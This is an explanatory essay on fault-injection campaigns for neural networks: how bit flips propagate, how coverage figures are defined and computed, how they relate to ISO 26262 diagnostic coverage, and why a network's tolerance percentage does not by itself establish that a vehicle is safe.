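# Does fault-injection coverage of a neural network support a safety claim for the whole system?

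## Fault injection, neural-network components and safety claims

Fault injection tests a computer by corrupting it on purpose. Engineers change a value in its memory, disturb one of its circuits or alter a running program, then compare the result with an unaltered run. After many runs, they count how often the corruption did no harm or set off a safeguard. The technique dates from the 1970s. Over the last decade, researchers have applied it to neural networks, trained programs that can, for example, detect pedestrians in a camera image or propose a path for a car.

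In most of these tests, the network runs alone on recorded data, without a car. The test yields a percentage, and developers have reason to want it to count as evidence that the finished product is safe. Whether it can depends on the many steps between a flipped bit in a memory chip and an injured person.

### From a particle strike to a braking decision

Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its neural network combines camera, radar and GPS data into estimates of the lane, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path. Planning software turns those estimates into acceleration and steering commands. While the system runs, the network's millions of learned numbers are stored in DRAM, the computer's main memory. If a high-energy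 particle produced by cosmic radiation passes through a memory chip, it can disturb the charge in one cell and change a stored 0 to a 1.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that engineers use to describe what follows. A fault is the cause, here the particle's disturbance of the cell. An error is the wrong internal state that results, here a number in the network that should be 0.5 and is now something else. A failure is incorrect service at the boundary of the component or system being considered. The network fails, for example, if it puts the car ahead at 60 metres when the true distance is 30.

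A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the chain repeats one level up. The planning software receives the figure of 60 metres and computes that the car does not need to slow down (an error), and the car does not brake (a failure of the whole driving system). Whether a collision follows depends on what the vehicle ahead does next. In injection studies, "fault" often means the flipped bit itself, because the flip is what is injected. This causes little confusion as long as the flip and the wrong output have separate names.

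The chain can also stop at any link. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system, because redundancy removes some and others affect values that the program overwrites or never needs. Memory with error correction, for example, repairs a single flipped bit in a stored word. Engineers call it masking when an error disappears before it changes the output, and silent data corruption when the output is wrong but nothing warns of it. An error in a learned number in memory is harder to mask, because the program reads the number repeatedly and has no reason to overwrite it. The particle that caused the error is gone in an instant, but as Zhao and colleagues note, the corruption persists from one camera frame to the next.

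### What a network computes, and what a flip does to it

A trained network is a long calculation with fixed numbers in it. The fixed numbers are the weights, which training has set. The input, say the brightness of each pixel, goes into a first layer of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

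Here the *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is another learned constant, and *f* might be a rule that replaces every negative sum with zero. The result *a* is an activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer outputs a score for each possible label, or a physical quantity such as a distance. One pass from input to output is an inference. The weights persist as long as the program runs, but the network recomputes its activations for every image.

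All of these numbers are stored as bits, and the effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it hits. A common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will swamp any sum it enters. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) gives the next exponent bit down, bit 29, as its example of a flip that significantly perturbs a weight. Flipping that bit changes 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

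Experiments fit this arithmetic. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator, a chip built for multiplication and addition, while it ran image classifiers. Flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, but flips in the sign and digit bits were not. Among the exponent bits, changing a 0 to a 1 was more likely to alter the answer than changing a 1 to a 0, because a very large value is hard for later layers to dilute, while a weight that shrinks to almost zero removes only one term among many.

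Most flips therefore have no visible effect. Li and colleagues also gathered estimates from several studies of the probability that a low-level fault reaches a network's output. The numerical estimates run from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The studies used different injection sites and number formats, so the range is rough, but "this network tolerates 99% of injected bit flips" is an ordinary result.

### Why engineers inject faults, and how

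Natural faults are too rare for a laboratory to learn much by waiting for them. Reliability engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. According to Li and colleagues, the strictest level of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allows the chip that runs the network fewer than 10 FIT from transient faults of this kind. Ten FIT is one failure in about 11,400 years, so a laboratory running a thousand such chips day and night would see one failure about every eleven years. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes injection as a way to speed up the occurrence of errors and failures.

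Faults can be injected physically, in simulation or through software. The first experimenters, in the 1970s, shorted connections on circuit boards. By the time *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) reviewed the field, physical methods included probes on a chip's pins, heavy-ion bombardment and strong electromagnetic fields, and engineers had tried pin-level injection on a railway interlocking computer. Simulation is useful to designers who have no hardware yet, but it relies on simplified assumptions. In software-implemented injection, a program alters values in memory or processor registers to imitate the effects of a hardware fault. This method is cheap and needs no special equipment, but it can only reach parts of the machine that software can access, and its timing is coarse. It suits neural networks well because their weights and activations are program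 data. A fault model is the stated assumption about what goes wrong, and *TreeFI* (2026), a recent example of software-implemented injection, uses the simplest common one, which is one independent bit flip at a time.

When experimenters speed up faults by choosing when they occur, they can no longer measure how often faults occur naturally. Hsueh and colleagues say that injection does not provide measures such as the mean time between failures. Arlat and colleagues conclude that a campaign estimates a conditional probability, which researchers must combine with the rate of real faults to describe a system's dependability.

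### Two different claims

The 99% figure is for one component, the trained network with the software that runs it, tested alone. The second claim, "this vehicle is acceptably safe", is about a whole system of sensors, other software, control, brakes and the machine itself, working in traffic.

Safety also differs from correct output. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and reliability as the continuity of correct service. An emergency brake that switches itself off and warns the driver at the slightest uncertainty can be quite unreliable and still fairly safe. A hazard is the step between a wrong output and an accident. Leveson (2019), in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. For example, following another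 car too closely is a hazard because it leads to a collision if that car brakes hard, though this usually doesn't happen.

Developers of safety-critical products write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), introduced the University of York's method for machine learning. The method treats confidence in the learned component as a core part of the safety case, and aims to justify the component's safety "when integrated into autonomous system applications". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. The method calls for 34 separate items of evidence, so one percentage from a bit-flip campaign could be only a small part of the evidence.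 Even these 34 items concern the learned component, whose own safety case developers build as part of developing the larger system.

The percentage of faults a network masks can be only loosely connected to the safety of the vehicle, because the number of wrong outputs also depends on how often faults occur. If particles corrupt the network's hardware 1,000 times per billion hours and the network masks 99% of the corruptions, 10 wrong outputs per billion hours remain. If they corrupt it 100,000 times, 1,000 remain, even though the network still masks 99%. Li and colleagues report that the accelerators in their original study exceeded the failure rates that safety standards suggest, although only a small fraction of the injected faults reached the output.

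### The inference in six premises

An argument from "this network tolerates 99% of injected bit flips" to "this vehicle is acceptably safe" needs all of the following premises. If any of them is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the percentage no longer helps to show it.

1. The coverage figure measures what its users take it to measure. Coverage is the probability that a fault meets with acceptable handling, given that it occurs, and even the choice of denominator can move the estimate a long way. Suppose that of 1,000 injected flips 900 land in values that the program never uses, safeguards catch 90, and 10 produce a wrong output. The network has tolerated 99% of all flips and 90% of those that had any effect. Arlat and colleagues leave the inactive ones out when they rate a safeguard by the errors it faces.

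2. The injected faults represent real ones. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, went through 160 papers and code repositories and found discrepancies between the faults that tools simulate and the failures that AI systems suffer in practice. The choice of faults can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues flipped two randomly chosen sign bits in openpilot's network and let a simulated car drive on: it broke the safe following distance in 0.5% of runs and never collided. When they searched for the most damaging pair of bits and flipped it at a dangerous moment, the car broke that distance in 42% of runs and hit the vehicle ahead in 24.5%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the search could also pick exponent bits, and by the experimenters' own account random sampling rarely finds such pairs among some 53 billion possibilities.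 But the reassuring number describes the road only if real flips fall as the random ones did.

3. The judgement made at the network's output tells whether a hazard follows. Li and colleagues count a run as corrupted when the top-ranked label changes. Their illustration is a truck that becomes a bird, which could well end in a collision. A truck that becomes a bus counts just the same and would probably make no difference to the braking. For a network that outputs a distance or a steering angle there is no label to compare, and somebody has to decide how large a deviation is unacceptable.

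4. The component behaves in the system as it did alone. On recorded data the network's output has no influence on the next image; in a moving car a small steering error changes what the camera records a moment later. Zhao and colleagues argue that tests of an isolated component have difficulty capturing such interactions. The computing platform may change too. Li and colleagues found a 260-fold difference in the rate of silent data corruption between two 32-bit number formats that differed only in how they divided their bits between exponent and digits.

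5. Monitors and backups work as credited when this particular component fails. A monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a component's behaviour and triggers a safe reaction. It can raise false alarms, and it can stay silent when it should not. A simple range check will stop a distance of 10³⁰ metres and let 60 metres pass where the truth is 30. Backups bring a further difficulty, which Avižienis and colleagues call common-mode failure: two channels that the designers took to be independent go wrong together.

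6. Other causes of harm have arguments of their own. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, starts from the observation that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components none of which has failed. A network can also simply be wrong with all its bits in order, because training left it with a weakness or because, as Yu and colleagues describe, the data it meets in use have drifted away from the data it learned from. Bit-flip campaigns are blind to this by construction. Li and colleagues compare each run with the network's own fault-free answer, so if the intact network already takes a truck for a bird, a flip that leaves the bird in place counts as tolerated.

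## How a bit-flip campaign on a neural network is run

A campaign is a planned series of injection runs. Before the first injection, testers make most of the decisions that affect the final percentage: which faults to allow, where to inject them and what to count as a failure.

### One campaign from start to finish

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a simple campaign on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network is based on the classic LeNet design and has four layers and about 3.3 million weights, all 32-bit floating-point numbers.

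Ruospo and colleagues first chose a fault model. It allowed one permanent "stuck-at" fault at a time, in which a memory bit holds 0 or 1 whatever the program writes to it. Many other campaigns use transient flips, and some set a fault rate instead of a fixed number of faults. In *RAPID-DNN* (2026), every eligible weight or activation has the same probability of corruption, so a large layer gets more faults than a small one. The experimenters can also confine the flips to the lowest bit, the higher-order bits or the sign bit.

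The fault model determines the list of fault sites. A site can be a weight, an activation or a register, a small store inside a processor that holds numbers during a calculation. Ruospo and colleagues listed only weights, and described each site by its layer, its connection, the bit and the value at which that bit sticks. That gives about 210 million possible faults. At 47 milliseconds per image and 37 test images, running all the faults one after another would take more than eleven years. They therefore drew between 9,000 and 9,700 sites at random from each layer, choosing the number to give the precision they wanted. Running the 37,684 sampled faults takes about 18 hours at the same speed.

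The paper's fault list includes each bit twice, once stuck at 0 and once stuck at 1. One of these is the value the bit already has, so about half of the injections change nothing.

Next, the program runs the network without faults on all 37 images and saves the outputs. Engineers call this the golden run. Then, for each fault on the list, the program corrupts the weight, runs all the images again, compares every output with the saved one, logs the differences and restores the weight. After the last fault, it counts the logged differences.

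How long a fault stays in place depends on what it hits. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) kept each set of corrupted weights for 1,000 images but gave every image a new activation fault, because a network reuses its weights from one image to the next and recomputes its activations for each image.

The comparison also needs a golden run that produces the same output every time. This is rarely a problem for image classifiers, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of language models, lists their non-determinism among the difficulties of tracing errors. If two fault-free runs can produce different text, a difference between the golden run and the faulty run does not by itself show that the fault had an effect.

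### Outcome classes

Studies use different names for the results of the comparison, but five classes cover them.

- Masked: the output is the same as in the golden run.
- Tolerable deviation: the output differs, but by less than the campaign's criterion allows. Ruospo and colleagues accept a change of less than 5% in the network's confidence in its top answer.
- Critical output: the output differs by more than the criterion allows, and nothing signals an error.
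- Detected error: some check notices the corruption. A common sign is a value of infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity).
- Crash or hang: the program stops or never finishes.

How a campaign counts detected errors and crashes affects what its final figure can support. Geissler and colleagues counted runs with infinities or NaNs separately, and assumed that the vehicle could switch to a fallback or repeat the calculation in time. On that assumption, these errors make the system less available but not less safe. Their campaign could not test the assumption, because it did not include the rest of the vehicle. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, left out faults that crash the program, because a crash is not silent. Neither study's rate of critical outputs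 includes the runs in which the network gave no usable answer.

### Where the tools act

Most campaigns inject faults inside the framework, the software library used to build and run a network. The two main frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, store weights and activations in arrays called tensors.

PyTorchFI corrupts activations through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a layer has computed its output (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, 2023). A hook receives that output and can overwrite any number in it before the next layer starts. Weights exist before the run, so the tool can change them in advance without a hook. Gräfe and colleagues built PyTorchALFI on top of PyTorchFI. It draws all the faults beforehand and saves them in a file, so that engineers can inject the same faults into an original network and a protected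 version. It covers convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the image, and fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. It cannot corrupt weights and activations in the same run.

TensorFlow represents a program as a graph of operations, and TensorFI corrupts the outputs of those operations. In *TensorFI* (2020), Chen, Narayanan and colleagues tested the tool on 12 machine-learning programs, including networks for autonomous vehicles. The original tool could inject faults only into activations. According to Ruospo and colleagues, a later version added support for weights and permanent faults. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) notes that TensorFI modifies every operation in the graph, whether or not the experiment requires it, and can fail if the graph contains an operation it doesn't support.

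Framework tools are convenient because the experimenter can specify a layer, a position and a bit. But they can only corrupt numbers that the framework exposes. They cannot corrupt the loop counters, memory addresses and registers used to carry out a matrix multiplication, so they provide little evidence about crashes and hangs.

LLFI, which Gräfe and colleagues list among the software-level injectors, works on the intermediate code that a compiler produces between source code and machine instructions, so an experimenter can corrupt an address as easily as the result of a multiplication. The tool needs the program in that intermediate form, but much of a network's arithmetic runs in libraries that vendors supply already compiled. It also misses registers and instructions that exist only after the compiler's last steps.

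NVBitFI can inject faults into compiled libraries on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks. Ruospo and colleagues describe how it inserts its own code into a GPU program as the program runs, without access to the source. It can therefore corrupt the result of a single instruction inside a vendor's library. It cannot reach circuits that no instruction addresses, such as the logic that schedules the work, and the experimenter must work out afterwards which part of the network an instruction belonged to.

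*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected faults into randomly chosen GPU instructions while language models were running, with 4,000 injection runs per model. On average, 21.7% of single-fault runs ended abnormally, a figure that includes both detected and silent errors. The paper argues that algorithm-level injection mainly produces wrong data and gives a narrower picture.

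### Which bits, formats and layers matter

A 32-bit floating-point number has the value

(−1)^*s* × 1.*f* × 2^(*E* − 127)

where *s* is the sign bit, *f* stands for the 23 fraction bits and *E* is the number stored in the eight exponent bits. For 0.5, *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit, which is bit 30 when counting from 0, gives 11111110, or 254, which is why the weight jumps to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit leaves the exponent as it was, so the weight stays between 0.5 and 1.

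Flipping bit 30 can have the opposite effect on another number. For 3.0, the stored exponent is 128, or 10000000, so flipping its top bit makes the exponent zero and the value almost zero. *TreeFI* measured how the effect of a flip depends on the original value by flipping one chosen bit in 65,536 activations of ResNet8, a small image classifier. The flip had little or no visible effect on accuracy in some ranges of values and reduced it sharply in others.

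Trained weights mostly lie close to zero. In the three classifiers Geissler and colleagues studied, the top exponent bit of a weight was therefore always 0 and the next three were almost always 1. Flipping one of those three shrinks the weight, and flipping a lower exponent bit changes it too little to matter. Only flipping the top bit can produce an enormous number, and this caused more than 99% of the wrong labels from single weight faults. Activations spread over a wider range, and for faults in them the top bit's share fell to 40% in the VGG-16 network and 25% in AlexNet, with other exponent bits and the sign bit causing the rest. Flips in the fraction bits never changed a correct label.

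An 8-bit integer format represents a weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.64 is stored as the integer 64, or 01000000. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −64 and turns the weight into −0.64. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.65. No flip can push the weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27, so the weights cannot take the very large values that cause most of the problems in floating point. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), an 8-bit version of a small network had no vulnerable parameter among its 62,600. The limited range protects the stored weights but not necessarily the scale, which is usually a floating-point number and affects many weights.

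Findings are less consistent about which layers are most sensitive to faults. Ruospo and colleagues found about 50% more unsafe outcomes in the convolutional layers of their digit reader than in its fully connected ones, but note that studies of transient faults had found the opposite. In a second network, the object detector Tiny YOLO, only the first convolutional layer stood out, and the results depended heavily on the image. With faults in that layer, an image of several horses produced about 10% more unsafe outcomes, and in one case the network detected a single sheep. Weights are generally more sensitive than activations, because one corrupted weight in a convolutional layer distorts a whole map of activations. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of object detectors, found that weight faults were about twice as likely as activation faults to change what the network detects.

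Faults can also affect some outputs of a network more than others. In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) corrupted the weights of YOLOP, which marks vehicles, drivable road and lane lines in a single pass, mostly by adding random noise, with bit flips as a further option. Lane-line detection degraded most, and the confidence of vehicle detections was less affected. Corrupting a whole row of weights did more damage than corrupting a single point.

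Ruospo and colleagues conclude that engineers must analyse each network separately, and that even updating the weights could change the result. A coverage figure applies only to the weights and number format that were tested. This seriously restricts its use in a safety argument, because developers of driving software retrain their networks repeatedly.

### What campaigns report, and how the criterion changes it

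The campaigns in this table differ in almost every choice described so far. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are standard collections of labelled pictures. Dave and Comma are networks that compute a steering angle from a camera image.

| Campaign | Network and data | Injections | Counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruospo and colleagues | LeNet-like network, 37 images of digits | 37,684 stuck-at faults in weights | Label changes, or confidence moves by more than 5% | All failures came from exponent bits |
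| Geissler and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, ImageNet | 100,000 flips per network for weights, and again for activations | Correct label becomes wrong | 1.8–2.4% for weights, 1.3–1.6% for activations |
| Chen and colleagues | Six image classifiers | 3,000 or 5,000 flips per network, in results of operations | Correct label becomes wrong | 14.92% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Dave and Comma, recorded driving | 5,000 flips per network | Angle is off by more than 15, 30, 60 or 120 degrees | 20.42% and 24.98%, averaged over the four limits |
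| *TreeFI* | ResNet8, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | All 9,437,184 activation faults | Top label changes | Worst at bit 30 and in the first three layers |
| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | Several language models | 4,000 runs per model | Any abnormal outcome | 21.7% with one fault, 85.6% with eight |
| Munir | YOLOP, driving scenes | 385 runs per fault pattern | A rule combining several measures of the output | Lane lines most sensitive |

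Image classifiers fail in about 2% of injections in one row and about 15% in another, although both studies count wrong labels after single flips. The number format probably explains much of the gap. Chen and colleagues used a fixed-point format, in which the decimal point has a set position and every high bit stands for a large amount. Geissler and colleagues studied floating-point weights, in which only one bit in 32 was dangerous.

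The choice of which bits to flip can change the rate just as much, even on the same network. Geissler and colleagues found that 2.4% of weight flips in VGG-16 produced a wrong label when any of the 32 bits could flip. Gräfe and colleagues, drawing on the same research, give 11.8% when only exponent bits could flip. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees "VGG-16 tolerates 97.6% of bit flips" needs to know which bits the experimenters flipped.

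The criterion matters most for object detectors, because they output a list of boxes rather than a single label that is right or wrong. Developers normally rate a detector by its average precision, a score for the whole data set. In *Hardware faults that matter*, single flips in the activations of a detector called Faster R-CNN, tested on street scenes, changed this score by less than 0.1%. But when the experimenters checked the images one by one, they found that in 0.7% of them a single flip removed more than 30% of the correct detections. The average hides these few images, and a good average doesn't help a car that misses a third of the objects around it. Permanent faults could be even worse, and in one driving sequence they created ghost objects covering up to 83% of the image area.

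Counting every missed or invented box goes to the other extreme, because it treats an error about a distant parked car as equal to one about a pedestrian in the road. Geissler and colleagues tried to separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones in images from traffic cameras. They counted a wrong label as critical if it made the object seem less vulnerable, for example a pedestrian labelled as a car or as background. By this rule, fewer than 41% of the wrong labels from weight faults were critical, against as many as 78% of those from activation faults. Weight faults tended to cause objects to be labelled as cars, while activation faults tended to cause them to be labelled as background. The rule assumes that excess caution does no harm, which is debatable because a car could brake on a motorway for a pedestrian who is not there.

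### Range limiting

Since a few huge values cause most wrong labels, the standard protection is to stop huge values from spreading. Engineers run the intact network on many ordinary images and record the largest activation in each layer. They use this maximum as a limit and add a check after the layer to catch anything above it. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) describes an early version that sets such values to zero. Ranger, a method by Chen and colleagues, reduces them to the limit and also applies the limit to some of the operations that follow.

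Suppose an activation should be 2, Ranger's limit is 10, and a bit flip changes the activation to 1,026. Ranger reduces it to 10. That is still five times the correct value, but one moderately wrong activation among thousands seldom changes the top label. In one test, a flip changed a steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47. With Ranger, the same fault gave 156.91.

Ranger cut classifiers' average rate of wrong labels from 14.92% to 0.44%. It added about 0.5% more computation and did not reduce accuracy in fault-free use. Geissler and colleagues found that more than 98% of the flips that produced a wrong label also pushed some activation past its limit, which explains why Ranger works so well. They got better results against weight faults by setting excessive values to zero than by reducing them to the limit. Chen and colleagues had rejected zeroing because it spoiled VGG-16's answer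 for three out of five inputs, though five inputs is a very small sample.

An error that stays inside the limits passes the check. A weight that shrinks to almost nothing or changes sign may never produce an unusually large activation, and a value that Ranger has cut down to 10 is still wrong. Such errors rarely matter for a classifier, because the top label only has to stay ahead of the others, but any error in a steering network's output is an error in the angle. Ranger reduced the Comma network's failure rate from 24.98% to 0.49%, but Dave's only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Dave's last step, an arctangent that can turn a small deviation into a large change of angle. When several bits flipped at once, the protected classifiers failed about as often as with one flip, but the protected steering networks failed more often.

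The range check has other gaps. Chen and colleagues did not inject faults into the last layer, where limiting the range does not help, and they suggest computing that small layer twice. A range check may catch little in an 8-bit network, because a change from 0.64 to −0.64 stays within the permitted range of weights. The limits also depend on the images engineers used to derive them, so a new environment may need new limits.

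Tighter limits catch more errors but interfere with normal operation. Chen and colleagues tested this on a retrained version of Dave. With the limit at the largest value seen in training, 2.23% of flips still changed the steering angle by more than 120 degrees. Lowering the limit to cut off the top 0.1% of normal values reduced that rate to 0.27% but raised the average steering error without faults from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

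## What a coverage figure measures and how precisely

The coverage percentage from a fault-injection campaign is an estimate of a probability. To use it in a safety argument, engineers need to know which probability it estimates and how far off it might be.

### Coverage as a conditional probability

Arlat and colleagues tie coverage to a predicate, which is a yes-or-no statement about an injection run, such as "the output stayed acceptable" or "the system signalled an error". Coverage is the probability that the predicate is true, given that a fault has occurred:

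*c* = P(predicate true | fault)

Testers estimate coverage by injecting randomly chosen faults and dividing the number of runs in which the predicate was true by the total number of runs. If the output stays acceptable in 9,900 of 10,000 runs, the estimate is 99%.

The condition to the right of the bar includes everything the testers fixed in advance, such as the fault model, the injection sites and the input data. The coverage figure depends just as much on the choice of predicate. In the earlier example of 1,000 flips, safeguards caught 90 and 10 produced a wrong output. The predicate "the output was acceptable or the system signalled an error" is true in 99% of those runs, but "the system signalled an error" is true in only 9%.

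Coverage also depends on how long the testers watch. Arlat and colleagues treat it as a function of time, because a safeguard may need a while to react and every run must end. A fault still undetected when the run ends counts as uncovered, so the estimate for a detection mechanism is pessimistic. For a predicate that must stay true throughout, such as "the steering angle is acceptable", stopping early makes the estimate optimistic, because the failure may come later. In a campaign that tests single images, the testers observe very little of the time for which a corrupted weight persists.

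"Coverage" has other meanings in the same literature. It can mean the share of possible faults that a campaign has injected. Ruospo and colleagues injected 37,684 of about 210 million possible faults in their digit reader (0.018%). Injecting a larger share would make their estimate more precise but would not change how many of the faults do harm. In software testing, code coverage is the proportion of a program's statements that the tests execute, and neuron coverage is the proportion of a network's units that become active on at least one test input. Neither involves a fault, so a test set could reach 100% neuron coverage even if a single flipped bit would ruin the network.

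### Diagnostic coverage and the targets of ISO 26262

The meaning most easily confused with campaign coverage is diagnostic coverage, the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. ISO 26262 uses it to judge whether a chip or circuit has enough protection against random hardware failures. Bağbaba (2022), in *Methods to Optimize Functional Safety Assessment for Automotive Integrated Circuits*, sets out the formulas. If an element fails at a rate λ, measured in FIT, and its safety mechanism has a diagnostic coverage of DC per cent, the residual rate is

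λ_RF = λ × (1 − DC/100)

Some elements have no safety mechanism at all. If a fault in one of them leads directly to a dangerous situation, it is a single-point fault, with rate λ_SPF. The single-point fault metric adds up both kinds over all the safety-related hardware:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

A companion figure, the latent fault metric, concerns faults that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices and that cause harm only in combination with a second fault. The standard also sets an absolute limit on the rate of dangerous hardware failures. Its 2018 edition describes this rate as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime. Reliability engineers had not commonly used this measure, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018).

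The targets depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Bağbaba lists these values:

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Hourly failure target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour) |

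Suppose a chip's weight memory fails at 900 FIT and its arithmetic units at 100 FIT. Error correction gives the memory a diagnostic coverage of 99.5%, and a self-test gives the arithmetic units 90%. The residual rates are 4.5 and 10 FIT, so the single-point fault metric is 1 − 14.5/1,000, or 98.55%. This is enough for ASIL C but not ASIL D. The total residual rate of 14.5 FIT also exceeds the hourly limit for ASIL D, even without counting combinations of two faults.

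Engineers take the failure rates from industry handbooks, test or field data, or expert judgement. For a standard mechanism such as error-correcting memory, they can often calculate the diagnostic coverage. Bağbaba warns that the calculated value may hold for the memory cells but not for the decoder circuit in front of them. For custom mechanisms, engineers need fault injection, which is why the standard includes injection campaigns.

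Diagnostic coverage counts only faults that a mechanism detects or controls, so a network's tolerance of bit flips is not diagnostic coverage. If 990 of 1,000 flips disappear inside the network, the other 10 produce critical outputs, and no mechanism checks anything, the network tolerates 99% of the flips but the diagnostic coverage is zero. ISO 26262 calls harmless faults "safe faults", but it defines them as faults that do not violate a safety goal. Safety goals are requirements on the vehicle, for example that it must not brake hard without cause, so a campaign on the network alone cannot check whether a fault is safe. Tolerance and diagnostic coverage can be confused because 99% is both an ordinary result for a network and the threshold for ASIL D.

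A chip can meet all three targets and still run a network that recognises pedestrians badly. ISO says in its summary of Part 5, which contains the hardware metrics, that the document does not address nominal performance.

### One chip, several percentages

Engineers who agree on the definition of diagnostic coverage can still get different values for the same chip. Bhowmik, Babukutty and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Functional Safety EDA Framework for Accurate Diagnostic Coverage Estimation*, compared two commercial fault simulators, one from Cadence and one from Synopsys. The researchers work at Delft University of Technology and the chipmaker NXP. They sorted each injected fault by whether it changed the circuit's output and whether a safety mechanism noticed it, and then calculated

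DC = detected faults / (detected faults + undetected faults that changed the output)

Faults that did neither drop out of the calculation.

The main test design was AutoSoC, an open-source automotive chip with error-correcting memories and some duplicated processor modules. The Cadence simulator gave a diagnostic coverage of 98.36% and the Synopsys simulator 96.12%. Neither could inject every kind of fault. For example, the Synopsys tool could not place transient faults on inputs and intermediate wires. Combining the two tools gave a coverage of 97.79% and increased the number of faults to 885,839, from 676,213 with the Cadence tool alone.

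Both 98.36% and 97.79% are in the ASIL C range. But the combined method first gave 95.88%, which would be ASIL B, and reached 97.79% only after the engineers reclassified some faults by hand. The Synopsys result is also in the ASIL B range. So the same chip's rating depended on the choice of tool and on a manual review. The combined figure includes more of the possible faults, which is a good reason to prefer it, but there was no independently known true value to compare it with.

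A smaller circuit in the same study shows how such differences arise. It contains a module and a duplicate, which are compared to detect faults. If the Cadence tool injects a fault at an input of the duplicate, the wrong value also spreads along the connecting wire to the original module. The Synopsys tool can confine it to the duplicate. These are different faults, and either could occur in a real chip. For the same list of 422 faults in this circuit, the published counts give a diagnostic coverage of 70% with the Cadence tool and 60% with the Synopsys tool.

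The choice of denominator can change the result even more, while the number of detected faults stays the same. In *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability And Automation For Validation And Metric Closure*, Cha, Garg and colleagues at Samsung and the tool vendor Siemens EDA drew a random sample of 4,782 faults from 636,046 in the processor core and cache of an automotive chip. The safety mechanisms detected 3,125 of them, or 65.35%. No test stimulus had activated 728 of the faults, so the engineers removed these and five others from the count, which raised the detected share to 77.18%. They also classified 575 faults as safe, using formal analysis and engineering judgement. Excluding those as well would give 90%. The formula that Bhowmik and colleagues use also excludes undetected faults that never reached an output, and would give 97.8%.

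Engineers can use any of these percentages, provided they multiply it by a failure rate that covers the same set of faults. If they exclude safe faults from the coverage calculation, they also have to exclude them from the failure rate. If a percentage is quoted without its denominator, they can't tell which failure rate to use.

### How idle memory improves the figure

Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, describe a more basic problem, which they call dilution. Suppose a program has 10,000 fault sites, and a bit flip at 1,000 of them causes a failure, so its coverage is 90%. A programmer then adds 10,000 sites in memory that the program never uses. Flips there do nothing, so 1,000 of 20,000 sites now cause failures and coverage rises to 95%. The program still fails as often as before,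 because particles cause twice as many flips in the larger memory and each flip is half as likely to cause a failure.

Schirmeier and colleagues demonstrated this on an eight-instruction program that prints "Hi". A fault site is one bit of memory at one moment. Of the program's 128 fault sites, 48 lead to a failure, so the coverage is 62.5%. They then began the program with four instructions that do nothing, which extended its running time and raised the coverage to 75%.

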